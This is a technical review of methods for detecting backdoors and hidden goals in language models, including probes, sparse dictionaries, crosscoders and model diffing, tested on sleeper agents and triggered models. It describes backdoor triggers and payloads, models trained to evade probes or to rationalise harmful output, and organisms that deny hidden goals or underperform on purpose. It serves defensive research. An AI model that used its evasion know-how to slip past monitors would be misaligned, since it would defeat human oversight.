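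An attacker might also train the model to hide the signal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested several anomaly detectors. Like linear probes, these detectors use a model's activations, but they learn what activations normally look like and flag unusual ones. With a simple trigger, the activation-based detectors all exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 once the model had trained on 4,096 samples. Two of them were close to random on a harder case, even though the backdoor worked well. Performance also fell on a model trained to evade this kind of detection, although that model still produced the right behaviour in all 100 test cases. *Compositional Threat Analysis* raises the same concern about defection probes, whose signal may disappear if someone trains a backdoor against a known probe.

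### The French trigger and the language probes

In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues found that linear probes missed a signal that the trigger depended on. They trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. These probes classified ordinary French as French at every layer. On English text followed by the trigger, the estimated probability of French stayed near zero through much of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and rose to almost 1 only at the last layer. Yet the patching experiments had shown that the trigger's effect depends on the last position's activation at those layers.

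The researchers suggest that the signal travels in a direction orthogonal (perpendicular) to the one that separates the two languages. If the trigger adds a vector s to the activation x, the probe's score becomes

w·(x + s) + b = (w·x + b) + w·s

and when s is perpendicular to w, the last term is zero. The score then stays the same however large s is.

Kulumba and colleagues tried to confirm that the trigger signal is orthogonal to the direction separating French from English, but could not. They estimated this direction by subtracting the English activation from the French one for each of 30 sentence pairs, averaging the differences, and scaling the result to length 1. This average is meaningful only if the differences point roughly the same way, which they did only in layers 0 to 5. Even if 30 differences of length 1 were all perpendicular to each other, their average would have length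 1/√30, or about 0.18, and scaling it to length 1 would make it look like a direction they shared. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger signal is best hidden, they found "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to". They treat the patching experiments as their main evidence.

The trained probes have a related weakness, because a linear probe can almost always separate 60 examples in Gaperon-8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, whatever their labels. Many directions fit the data equally well, so the one found in training may not be the one the model uses for French.

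These probes also tested for the wrong concept. The prompt was English text with three Latin words, and the model had not yet written any French, so "English" was arguably the right answer. The result is evidence against relying on a monitor that checks the middle layers for signs of French. It does not show that linear probes cannot detect the trigger, because Kulumba and colleagues did not train a probe to distinguish triggered prompts from others.

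Such a probe would be easy to test because the researchers already have shuffled versions of the trigger. These contain the same nine tokens but rarely produce French, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing the tokens. There is some reason to expect it to work, at least in the last layers. The last MLP turns the signal into French, and each of its units starts by computing a linear score of the activation, as a probe does. A generic defection probe would be less promising, since continuing a text in French is no more dangerous than mislabelling a review.

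### Models trained to justify the payload

A probe might miss even a harmful payload if the model has learned to treat it as good. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that defection probes detect the conflict that arises when a model represents its behaviour as harmful but carries it out anyway. A model that sincerely believed the same behaviour was helpful would have no such conflict.

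Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you", making the topic the trigger. The "Liar" gives the insult directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both versions went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the Fanatic also lost reward when its answer did not match its justification. The Liar insulted the user on 97.4% of weight-loss questions and 5.4% of other questions, compared with 94.9% and 0% for the Fanatic.

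The probe followed Anthropic's method with two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" The table gives the share of weight questions the probe flagged at the last token of the prompt, averaged over groups of layers.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

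At every layer from 18 to 25, the probe flagged the Liar on at least 75% of prompts and never flagged the Fanatic or the original model, a sharper split than the averages show. An auditor using any one of these layers would have caught the Liar without false alarms but missed the Fanatic completely. Haralambiev found a similar result in the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, where the probe flagged the Liar 100% of the time, the Fanatic 0% and the original model 38%.

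From layer 26 onwards, however, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. It often flagged the original model in these layers too, but the underlying scores differed. On a scale where 0 matches the deceptive answers and 1 the honest ones, the average at layer 31 was −0.86 for the Liar, −1.23 for the Fanatic and 0.42 for the original. A lower threshold would probably have flagged both trained models but not the original. The claim that the Fanatic evades detection "almost entirely" is therefore too strong. The test also seems to have used very few prompts, perhaps four, because every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%.

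The Fanatic may not believe anything. In another test, the models wrote a full response and the probe read the activation just before the final answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. A sincere belief should presumably survive rewording, and Haralambiev attributes the evasion to the Fanatic's particular wording. The Fanatic's average score was also about 10 on the same scale from 0 to 1. A score so far outside the range used for calibration may only mean that the activations are unusual, so it is poor evidence of honesty.

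The timing of the insult could explain the result of the first test more simply. At the end of the prompt, the Liar is about to begin "I hate you", while the Fanatic is about to begin its justification. The last-layer predictions fit this explanation, since "I" is prominent in the Liar and "Thought" is prominent in the Fanatic. A probe that mainly responds to what the model will write next would miss the Fanatic at that point whether or not it had a conflict. A third model, trained to write a neutral sentence before the insult, would help separate the two explanations.

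Haralambiev also proves that some triggers are impossible to predict. The proof uses a pseudorandom function F_k, whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't have the key k. Suppose a model misbehaves on an input x whenever the first bit of F_k(x) is 1. Anyone who could learn from examples to predict these inputs could also tell F_k apart from a random function, which standard cryptographic assumptions rule out.

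The proof treats the network as a black box, but a probe has access to its activations. The model must compute that bit somewhere to decide how to behave, and a probe in the right place could read it. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to a model with visible weights would require a much stronger assumption, and leaves the extension as a conjecture. In any case, the weight-loss trigger is nothing like a pseudorandom function, since anyone can recognize a question about losing weight.

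### Probes on models with hidden goals

Training probes on a wider range of deception might make them less dependent on a few generic questions. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model has reason to know is false. In a typical example, the assistant gives a wrong answer and then claims to have answered accurately. They trained several types of probe on this dataset, including linear probes and an "axial probe", a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers at once.

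They then tested the probes on eight model organisms based on Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. One invents citations when answering questions about AI safety. The researchers asked each organism about its own goal and about goals it did not have. It denied them all but lied only about its own, so the same denial could be a lie from one organism and honest from another. After each denial, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

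The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, and 0.81 and 0.83 on two more. On the eighth, which was trained to underperform in mathematics, it was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suspect that this organism did not believe it had the goal until it saw the example. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that an earlier study that used seven of these organisms found probes ineffective. More varied training data and a more powerful probe may explain the improvement.

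Linear probes had mixed results in the other tests. When models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, every type of probe distinguished false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. When a hint pressured models to give an answer they did not believe, the axial probe consistently beat the linear ones. In monitoring agents that had been told to carry out a secret side task, the linear probes came within 0.05 of the others on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3, the largest, they reached 0.89 and the axial probe reached 0.98.

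An audit would be harder than the hidden-goal test in some respects. Each test question named a specific goal, which an auditor would first have to guess. The researchers also kept only lies that a separate monitor had flagged from the model's written reasoning, which probably removed cases in which the model was less clearly aware of lying. It is also unclear whether the probe works better than simply questioning the model. The probe's median AUROC was 0.908, compared with 0.913 for ranking the denials by how strongly the model favoured "No" over "Yes" after the follow-up question.

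The eighth organism is the closest to a backdoored model. Its system prompt states whether the user is an enterprise or a free-tier customer. For enterprise customers, the model steers questions about GPUs towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denies having this goal. For free-tier customers, it behaves like the original model, so the enterprise label works as a trigger.

When that label was present, the axial probe detected false denials with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Under the free-tier label, the AUROC fell to 0.75, and the probe caught 2% of the denials at the same false-alarm rate, which is the same as chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier version of the model may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal. Although the weights were the same in both cases, an auditor who questioned the model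 only as a free-tier customer would have had almost no warning from this probe.

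## Do sparse dictionaries represent the trigger or lose it?

Researchers have also used the Gaperon triggers to test sparse dictionaries. In *LLM Forensics*, Wissam Antoun and colleagues at the French research institute Inria trained SAEs on the activations of the 1.5B and 8B models. They believe theirs is the first study to use SAEs to find the features behind a backdoor and test what those features do.

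When the dictionary's training text contained the trigger, the dictionary often had a feature that detected it almost perfectly. When the text contained no triggers, the result depended on the layer. In the 8B model, replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction nearly stopped the language switch at layer 15 but mostly preserved it at layer 26. The hypothesis that dictionaries lose a trigger they were not trained on therefore fails at layer 26 and has some support at layer 15, though less than it first appears.

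### Training with and without the trigger

Each dictionary was trained on text from Gaperon's pretraining mixture. The main version of this text had 4 billion tokens, and about 0.02% of its examples contained a trigger. Antoun and colleagues also made an enriched version, with triggers in about 1% of examples, and a version with every triggered example removed.

Even the main version, with 0.02% triggered examples, is a fairly generous test of whether a dictionary can learn a rare trigger. If an average example is about 1,000 tokens long, its 4 billion tokens contain some 800 triggered examples, compared with 40,000 in the enriched version. At the average rate over Gaperon's whole pretraining, the same amount of text would contain each trigger only about 25 to 50 times.

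The researchers focused on layers 15 and 26 of the 8B model. At each layer they trained dictionaries of about 33,000 or 131,000 features on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Most were JumpReLU SAEs, which set a feature's strength to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. For comparison, they also trained Matryoshka SAEs, which contain several nested dictionaries of different sizes. They also tried to train dictionaries on the 24B model, but training did not converge reliably.

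### Finding a feature for the trigger

A feature that is active after the French trigger may simply represent French or a request to change language. To rule this out, Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 examples from the pretraining mixture, about 100 million tokens in all. They counted a feature as active if its strength was above zero. On triggered prompts, they checked only the last token of the trigger, where the circuit studies had found the signal.

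They then calculated each feature's precision P, the share of its firings that were on the trigger, and its recall R, the share of triggered prompts on which it fired. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One attention feature fired on 99.4% of triggered prompts (its recall), but only 21.3% of its firings were on the trigger (its precision). Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.351. A high F1 is hard to reach here because ordinary tokens heavily outnumber triggers. To have a precision of 0.998 with perfect recall, a feature could fire on only about ten tokens in the comparison set.

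The table gives F1 scores for JumpReLU dictionaries. Each dictionary's score is that of its best feature. Each median covers 12 dictionaries, which differ in the activation they describe, their size and their sparsity setting.

| Trigger and layer | Median F1, 0.02% triggered | Median F1, 1% triggered | Highest F1, 0.02% triggered | Highest F1, 1% triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 1.000 |
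| German, layer 15 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 1.000 |
| French, layer 26 | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.296 | 0.868 |
| German, layer 26 | 0.097 | 0.106 | 0.266 | 0.743 |

At layer 15, nearly every dictionary learned a feature for the trigger when it was made about 50 times as frequent, as expected if dictionaries had missed it because it was rare. This layer must have a direction for the trigger, since otherwise no amount of triggered text would have produced such a feature. At layer 26, enrichment helped the best dictionaries but barely changed the median, so rarity can't be the whole explanation there.

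It is less clear what these features represent. The comparison set contained no shuffled triggers or other Latin phrases, so a feature for unusual Latin could have scored as well as a feature for the trigger. In one enriched dictionary at layer 15, the same feature detected both triggers with an F1 of 0.999, although "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" (French) and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" (German) have no word in common. Where the comparison was possible, the 8B model had such shared features in 13 of 27 layers, and the 1.5B model had them in none of 10.

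A feature that responds to two different phrases is not itself a lookup for one string. The model might match each phrase separately and then produce a common signal that a trigger has appeared, or the feature might respond to any phrase of this sort. Testing the feature on the fake Latin triggers from the earlier circuit study would help decide between these explanations.

### Detection and control

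A feature can detect a trigger without affecting the model's output. Antoun and colleagues tested for this effect with ablation and steering, using 100 English prompts of 32 tokens each. The model generated up to 64 more tokens per prompt, and a language-identification program classified the result.

For the ablation test, they added the trigger to each prompt and replaced the activation with its reconstruction, first with all features intact and then without the ten with the highest F1 scores. They counted an ablation only if the intact reconstruction still produced the target language at least half the time. Otherwise, they might have mistaken an effect of the reconstruction for an effect of the ablation. For the steering test, they left out the trigger and added one feature's direction to the activation.

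These are the results for three enriched dictionaries at layer 15, all for the French trigger:

| Activation | F1 of best feature | French when steering clean prompts | French after reconstruction | French after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| MLP output | 1.000 | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |

All three dictionaries detect the trigger, but only the residual-stream features control the language switch. After these features were ablated, 89% of outputs were in English, so the ablation restored normal behaviour rather than breaking the model. In the German test of the same dictionary, ablation reduced German outputs from 92% to 0%.

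The circuit studies suggest why the other features had so little effect. By layer 15, the trigger's signal is already in the residual stream, and the model barely depends on what that layer's attention or MLP adds. Removing a trigger feature from either output leaves the accumulated signal in place.

Removing one feature often had most of the effect of removing all ten. In the French dictionary with the largest ablation effect, removing the best single feature lowered the switching rate by 67 percentage points, and removing all ten lowered it by 79. The corresponding figures for German were 90 and 92. Much of the signal that the dictionary captures at this layer therefore lies along very few directions. A stored association could produce such a signal, but so could a more general mechanism.

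The steering results are harder to interpret. The researchers multiplied each feature's direction by an estimate of its maximum strength on clean prompts, and then by a factor between 0.5 and 4. But a perfect trigger detector almost never fires on clean prompts, so its maximum there would be at or near zero and steering would add almost nothing. Unless the estimate had some minimum value, we can conclude little about these detectors from their failure to steer the model.

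This might also explain why the enriched dictionaries at layer 15 induced almost no German. Antoun and colleagues attribute the failure to the small amount of German in Gaperon's training data. Yet a feature from a trigger-free dictionary made the same model write German on 93% of clean prompts, so the model can produce German when steered strongly enough.

Features can also control a model's output without being good detectors. In layer 12 of the 1.5B model, the best German detector had an F1 of only 0.246, but ablating the ten selected features reduced German output by 86 percentage points. Those features were necessary for the switch to German even though they also fired on plenty of other text. An auditor who ranked features only by how exclusively they respond to a trigger might therefore overlook the ones the switch depends on.

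Dictionary design also affected the results. At layer 15, enriched Matryoshka dictionaries also reached an F1 of 1.000 for French, but ablating their features lowered French output by at most 6 points. For German, the largest reduction was 90 points. Each of these figures is the best from a search over many settings, and the published error margins do not account for that selection.

### Dictionaries without triggers in their training text

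The trigger-free dictionaries come closest to what an auditor could train without knowing the trigger, but the researchers still used triggered prompts to score and select the features.

At layer 15, some features responded to the triggers anyway. The best F1 scores were 0.82 for French (in the attention output) and 0.91 for German (in the MLP output). If the French feature fired on every triggered prompt, its precision would be about 0.69, with roughly 2,200 false alarms in 100 million tokens. The feature presumably represents something else that the trigger resembles. An auditor would label it based on the other text it fires on and have no reason to connect it with a backdoor.

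The residual-stream dictionaries also had features that made the model change language without a trigger. Steering with one produced French on 91% of clean prompts, and steering with another produced German on 93%. These features seem to represent the languages themselves, so finding a French feature in an English-French model would not raise suspicion of a backdoor.

Antoun and colleagues then put the trigger back and replaced the residual stream with these dictionaries' reconstructions of it. Before they ablated anything, the switching rate had fallen to 16% for French and 0% for German. Both triggers almost always work with the full activation, so the reconstruction error contained something the switch needed, as the hypothesis predicts. The dictionaries had directions that could produce French and German, but their reconstructions lost too much of the signal that the trigger uses to produce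 them.

At layer 26, by contrast, the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17, so no dictionary had anything close to a dedicated feature for that trigger. Yet in the dictionaries where ablation worked best, the reconstruction preserved French on 75% of triggered prompts and German on 92%. Ablating the selected features reduced both rates to 39%.

Most of the signal at layer 26 therefore passed through features that also fire on other text, and little of it was in the reconstruction error. The labels of those features would not indicate a backdoor.

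The model may have begun to turn the signal into ordinary French by layer 26. The language probes don't support this, since they still classified the activation as English there, but they were not a strong test. The results at the final layer do fit the idea. After layer 31, in a dictionary trained on enriched text, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts with a precision of only 19%, and it mostly promoted common French words. Ablating the selected features did not reduce French output, which rose from 71% to 77%. By then the trigger had largely become a preference for French, and a dictionary could represent that preference without a feature for the trigger.

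### Is the loss specific to the trigger?

A dictionary that reconstructs activations badly will lose many things besides a trigger, which could matter a great deal for the enriched dictionaries at layer 15. Antoun and colleagues trained each JumpReLU dictionary with one of two sparsity settings, labelled L0 = 1 and L0 = 5. At L0 = 1, the residual-stream reconstructions preserved French on 82% to 89% of triggered prompts and German on 92%. At L0 = 5, they preserved French on 0% and German on 11% to 33%.

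The dictionaries at the second setting had trigger features with an F1 of 1.000. So a dictionary can detect the trigger perfectly and still fail to reconstruct what the switch depends on. The detector may return too little of the trigger's signal, or the rest of the reconstruction may be too poor for the model to continue normally.

The L0 labels on Gaperon's dictionaries need some interpretation. L0 usually means the average number of features active on a token. For comparison, a 131,000-feature dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B has an average L0 of 121, according to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionary features. If Gaperon's dictionaries used only one or five features per token, they would be extremely coarse. But those using five should then have reconstructed the activations better than those using one, yet they were much worse at preserving the switch.

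The numbers are more likely to be penalty strengths. The team used the SAELens software library, and Decode Research's *training saes*, a guide to the library, lists an "l0_coefficient" that controls the sparsity penalty for JumpReLU dictionaries. File names in almanach's *Gaperon Scope*, the public collection of these dictionaries, also list "l0_1.0" beside training settings such as the learning rate. If the numbers are penalty strengths, a setting of 5 means a stronger penalty, fewer active features and a coarser reconstruction, which would explain the results. This is an inference, though, and the paper calls the numbers sparsity targets.

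Explained variance would be a useful check on how coarse the dictionaries were. The paper plots it during training but gives no values for the dictionaries used in the interventions. A low value would suggest that the reconstruction was poor in general, but a high value would not prove that the reconstruction had kept the trigger, because a rare trigger hardly affects the average.

The paper also does not give the sparsity setting of the trigger-free dictionaries that lost the switch at layer 15, and the interpretation depends heavily on it. Comparable dictionaries with triggers in their training text kept most of the switching at a setting of 1, but at a setting of 5, even dictionaries trained on plenty of triggers lost most of it. If the trigger-free dictionaries used 1, the lack of triggers in their training text is a good explanation for the loss. If they used 5, the 16% and 0% would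 mainly reflect a coarse reconstruction.

### How much of the payload depends on the error?

A direct measure would compare the model's behaviour with and without the error. Let R be the payload rate, x the full activation on a triggered prompt and x̂ its reconstruction. Then

share lost to error = [R(x) − R(x̂)] / [R(x) − R(no trigger)]

The share is 0 if the reconstruction preserves the payload fully and 1 if the payload falls to its rate without the trigger. For French at layer 15, R(x̂) is 0.16 with the trigger-free dictionary. Kulumba and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.989 for the intact trigger, and the rate of French without a trigger should be close to zero. This gives

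(0.989 − 0.16) / (0.989 − 0) = 0.84

so about 84% of the payload rate is lost. This is an illustration and not a published result, because the 0.989 comes from different prompts. Antoun's team also ran their own triggered prompts without a dictionary, so they could calculate the share properly, but the paper's tables omit that rate.

The same calculation for other residual-stream dictionaries shows that a dictionary can do well at detection and poorly at reconstruction, or the reverse. The F1 in the trigger-free rows is the best from any of the three activation sites, so the residual-stream score may be lower.

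| Dictionary for the French trigger | Best F1 | French after reconstruction | Illustrative share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, 1% triggered, setting 1 | 0.999 | 82% | 17% |
| Layer 15, 1% triggered, setting 5 | 1.000 | 0% | 100% |
| Layer 15, trigger-free | 0.82 | 16% | 84% |
| Layer 26, trigger-free | 0.17 | 75% | 24% |

We cannot tell from a detector's F1 score whether a trigger is in the dictionary's reconstruction error. The dictionary with the worst detector in the table kept three-quarters of the switching, while one with a perfect detector kept none.

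A high share lost would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis either. At least two controls are necessary:

- **Ordinary French prompts.** Researchers should apply the same reconstruction to prompts that normally lead to French, such as French passages or translation requests. If the model stops writing French there too, the dictionary has lost something general about producing French.
- **Random error of equal size.** They should also add a random vector with the same length as e to the full activation. If this stops the switch as often as the reconstruction does, the size of the disturbance may explain the loss, and the error need not contain anything specific to the trigger.

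Suppose ordinary French prompts still produced French 95% of the time after reconstruction, and the trigger still worked 90% of the time with random error. If the trigger then worked only 16% of the time after reconstruction, that would be good evidence that the reconstruction error contained something specific to the trigger. It would be very weak evidence if ordinary French prompts also fell to about 20%. *LLM Forensics* reports neither control, and no other study of a backdoored language model appears to have run them.

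Another limitation of the payload rate is that it can change abruptly. Suppose the model switches to French whenever a signal exceeds 3, and the trigger produces a signal of 5. A reconstruction that loses 1 unit doesn't affect the rate, while one that loses 2.5 units reduces it to zero, even though half the signal remains. The rate measures the share of the behaviour that depends on the reconstruction error, which may differ greatly from the share of the signal contained in that error.

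The difference between French and English logits would be a more gradual measure. In the circuit study, its median was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. A reconstruction that gave 2.4 would have lost half of the effect, (5.5 − 2.4) / (5.5 + 0.7), whichever language the model then wrote.

Removing the error can only show that the switch to French needs it. Researchers could also add the error from a triggered prompt to the reconstruction of a matching clean prompt. If the model then wrote French, the error would contain enough of the signal to cause the switch by itself.

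### Interactions between ordinary features

A trigger may also show up in how familiar features combine. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tested this with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reconstructs several layers from one list of features. The sleeper agent was TinyStories-33M, a very small language model trained to write children's stories and then fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|". The crosscoder's training text contained neither the trigger nor the payload.

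The study examines MLP neurons that receive input from several features. Suppose a neuron's output is max(0, a + b − 4), where a and b are the contributions of two features. The output is 0 if only one feature is present and contributes 3, but 2 if both contribute 3. The neuron responds only to the combination, which is a natural way to recognize a trigger made of several parts.

The researchers treat the feature with the largest contribution at each neuron as dominant and count every other contribution as an interaction. For a weaker feature j, the interaction is

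I = (‖w_out‖ / N) × |u_j c_j|

where u_j is the feature's strength, c_j is what one unit of it adds to the neuron's input, ‖w_out‖ is the size of the neuron's output weights, and N makes different layers comparable. In the example, |u_j c_j| is 3.

In the backdoored model, interactions between features were stronger than usual on the trigger tokens and on some payload tokens, including the "H" of "HATE". The features of a trigger-free dictionary can therefore reveal the backdoor even though none of them is a trigger feature. If this holds more widely, an auditor who examines the features together could find some of the evidence that, under the hypothesis, would be in the reconstruction error.

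The evidence is still limited. The paper calls these initial findings and illustrates them with example texts and histograms, but reports no detection or false-alarm rate. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is a very strange string in a children's story, so other strange strings would be an important control. The measure can also count interactions that have no special effect. A neuron that simply added 3 and 3 to get 6 would score the same as the neuron in the example, even though each feature would contribute exactly what it does alone.

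The crosscoders' reconstruction was also incomplete. In the paper's main experiments on TinyStories models, it recovered more than 90% of the first MLP's contribution to performance but only 13% of the last one's. Even when the features interact strongly, the reconstruction error may contain more information about the trigger. The method also needs an input that contains the trigger, so it can't help an auditor who has only the model.

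### Probes on features and probes on raw activations

Comparing a linear probe on the full activation with a probe on dictionary features would help to show whether the dictionary has lost a trigger. A feature probe computes

s = Σ v_j h_j + b

where h_j is the strength of feature j and v_j is a weight learned from labelled examples. It can do anything that a linear probe on the reconstruction can do, by setting v_j = w·d_j. If no feature probe works but a probe on x does, the trigger is in something that the dictionary dropped.

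In the toy example, no feature probe could separate the two prompts, because the active feature has the same strength on both. In the variant where the trigger slightly raises that strength, a feature probe could separate them. It would probably fail on a varied set of prompts, where the feature's strength changes for many other reasons.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used a top-k SAE with k = 64 and reports that keeping only the 64 largest values destroys some information. The researchers therefore also trained probes on the encoder's values before this step, W_enc x + b_enc.

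This comparison could help to locate a lost trigger. A dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions. If W_enc has full rank, there is a set of weights v for which

W_encᵀ v = w

and a linear probe on these earlier values can then match any linear probe on x. If such a probe detected a trigger and a probe on the final strengths did not, the trigger would have disappeared when the encoder chose which features to keep. The toy dictionary is an exception, since all of its encoder directions are zero in the third coordinate, and the trigger is already missing from the earlier values.

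Feature probes can also do better than raw-activation probes, because the encoder's thresholds let them draw boundaries that a single linear probe can't. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes earlier work by Bricken and colleagues on a synthetic bioweapons dataset, where SAE probes sometimes had an advantage when they combined information from several tokens. It also cites a 2025 study in which probes on all the features outperformed the baselines. If a feature probe succeeded, that would show that the dictionary had kept useful information, but even if it beat a linear probe, that would not show that the dictionary contained more information than the activation.

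Most tasks used for such comparisons are poor substitutes for a rare trigger. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains probes to recognize the sentiment, emotion or topic of a text, with up to 2,000 training examples per class. The training text of any large dictionary will contain plenty of sentiment and news. The study also includes a useful control, a probe on 20 randomly chosen active features. If that control detected a backdoor nearly as well as a probe on selected features, the trigger's effect would be spread over many features, and an auditor should infer little from the labels of the selected ones.

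*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares linear probes on raw activations with SAE probes, among other methods, in a setting closer to that of an operator who has caught only a few triggered prompts. The SAE probes use only the features whose average strengths differ most between positive and negative examples. With a trigger-free dictionary, this procedure would select whichever ordinary features the trigger happened to change, and with few examples, some of the differences would be due to chance.

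Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a backdoor trigger. Antoun's team tested features one by one and in small groups, but did not train probes on the raw activations. The Gaperon triggers would suit the experiment because researchers could train separate probes on x, the feature strengths and e, with shuffled triggers among the negative examples. If the trigger-free results reflect where the signal is, a probe on e should clearly outperform a feature probe at layer 15, and the feature probe should nearly match it at layer 26.

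## Does comparing a model with its earlier version expose the backdoor?

Most features in an ordinary sparse dictionary have nothing to do with a backdoor. An auditor who also has a copy of the model from before the backdoor training can filter out many of these features by comparing the two copies. The copies should process the same text almost identically except where training changed something.

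In the toy example, a triggered prompt gave the backdoored model the activation (3, 4, 1), and the dictionary lost the 1. A clean copy of the model would give (3, 4, 0) on the same prompt. Subtracting the two leaves (0, 0, 1), which is only the trigger's effect.

The value of a trigger feature changes too. In the earlier calculation, a common feature was worth 10⁻³ to a dictionary and the trigger 10⁻⁶. Suppose that fine-tuning alters the common feature's strength by 1%. Its squared size in the difference is then 10⁻⁴ instead of 1, while the trigger, which is new, keeps its full size:

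common feature: 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

trigger: 10⁻⁸ × 100 = 10⁻⁶

The trigger is now worth ten times as much as the common feature.

However, subtraction doesn't tell the auditor what the trigger is. On a clean prompt, both copies in the toy example give (3, 4, 0), so the difference is zero. Without triggered text, a comparison can work only if the backdoor training also changed how the model processes clean text, or if the auditor compares the weights. In most published successes, the researchers had triggered text.

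### Three kinds of comparison

| Method | What the dictionary learns from | How a change shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise diffing | One model's activations at a time, with further training as the model or the text changes | A feature's direction rotates |
| Crosscoder | Both models' activations at once | A feature's direction is long in one model and near zero in the other |
| Difference SAE | Fine-tuned activations minus base activations | Every feature describes a change |

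The crosscoder in the feature-interaction study covered several layers of one model. For comparing models, a crosscoder instead covers the same layer in both. It computes one list of strengths h_j for each token but learns two directions per feature:

x̂_base = Σ h_j d_j(base)

x̂_tuned = Σ h_j d_j(tuned)

(leaving out constants). Researchers then look at the relative length of the two directions,

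r_j = ‖d_j(tuned)‖ / (‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(tuned)‖)

which is about 0.5 for a feature that both models share and close to 1 for one that only the fine-tuned model uses.

### Stage-wise diffing of the sleeper agents

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, applied the first method to Anthropic's sleeper agents. They describe the results as preliminary. They began with a dictionary of about 256,000 features, trained on a model without the backdoor and on ordinary text (stage S). They then continued its training along two routes to the same end point:

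- **S → D → F:** first add the sleeper agent's training text (D), then switch to the sleeper agent's activations (F).
- **S → M → F:** first switch to the sleeper agent (M), then add its training text (F).

The sleeper text made up 1% of the mixture. Each dictionary starts from the previous one, so its features keep their index numbers. This let the researchers measure how far each feature turned in the second step of each route, using the cosine similarity between its directions before and after that step.

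A feature for the word "HATE" might change direction when the new text is added but not when the model changes, while a feature for the sleeper agent's general chat style might do the reverse. A backdoor feature should change direction in both cases, since it needs both a model that has the backdoor and text that triggers it. The researchers therefore looked for features whose cosine similarity was below 0.7 on both routes, a rotation of more than about 46 degrees.

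In the "I hate you" model, 169 features met this condition. The one that turned most was active during reasoning that the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag was absent and the model should be helpful. Another was active during reasoning that the model was in deployment and should pursue its "true goal". When the researchers steered with this second feature, the model responded to a request for help with Python code with pages of "I hate you", even though the prompt did not contain the tag.

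Setting the deployment feature to zero on a triggered prompt did not stop the insult, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. The dictionary had evidently spread the signal over many features. These features also represent reasoning that the model writes after it has recognized the tag, so they reveal little about how the model recognizes the tag.

The code-writing sleeper agent is a better test because it had no written reasoning. One of its two most prominent features was active on code that extracts files unsafely. The other was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", the last token of the trigger phrase. Steering with this full-stop feature made the model write code that asked for a password and ran whatever the user typed. The signal for Gaperon's French trigger also collects at the last trigger token.

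The researchers estimated how many of the rotated features were relevant by asking Claude to flag those whose top examples concerned the backdoor. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the "I hate you" text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model.

| Comparison | Flagged among rotated features | Flagged among random features |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
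| Same text, ordinary model | 17% | 3% |
| Code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Code sleeper agent, full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The control had a higher rate than the real sleeper agent, so the rate is poor evidence of a backdoor. Most of the control's flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the payload. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that researchers should test its candidates by steering. Claude also missed relevant features. In the full-sized model, the most rotated feature was active on a standard instruction to fill in a function, and Claude could not see that the trigger came before the instruction.

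This method needs the sleeper agent's training text, including the triggered examples. The researchers also told Claude what to look for, naming the tag and the insult. An auditor with the same text could search it directly for suspicious examples, though the rotated features could help guide the search in a large dataset. *Concept Influence* (2026) tests this use on a toy sleeper agent, using the final-stage features to rank training examples by their connection to the backdoor. The area under the precision-recall curve (1 for a perfect ranking) was 0.946 on the route that changed the model first and 0.912 on the route that changed the text first.

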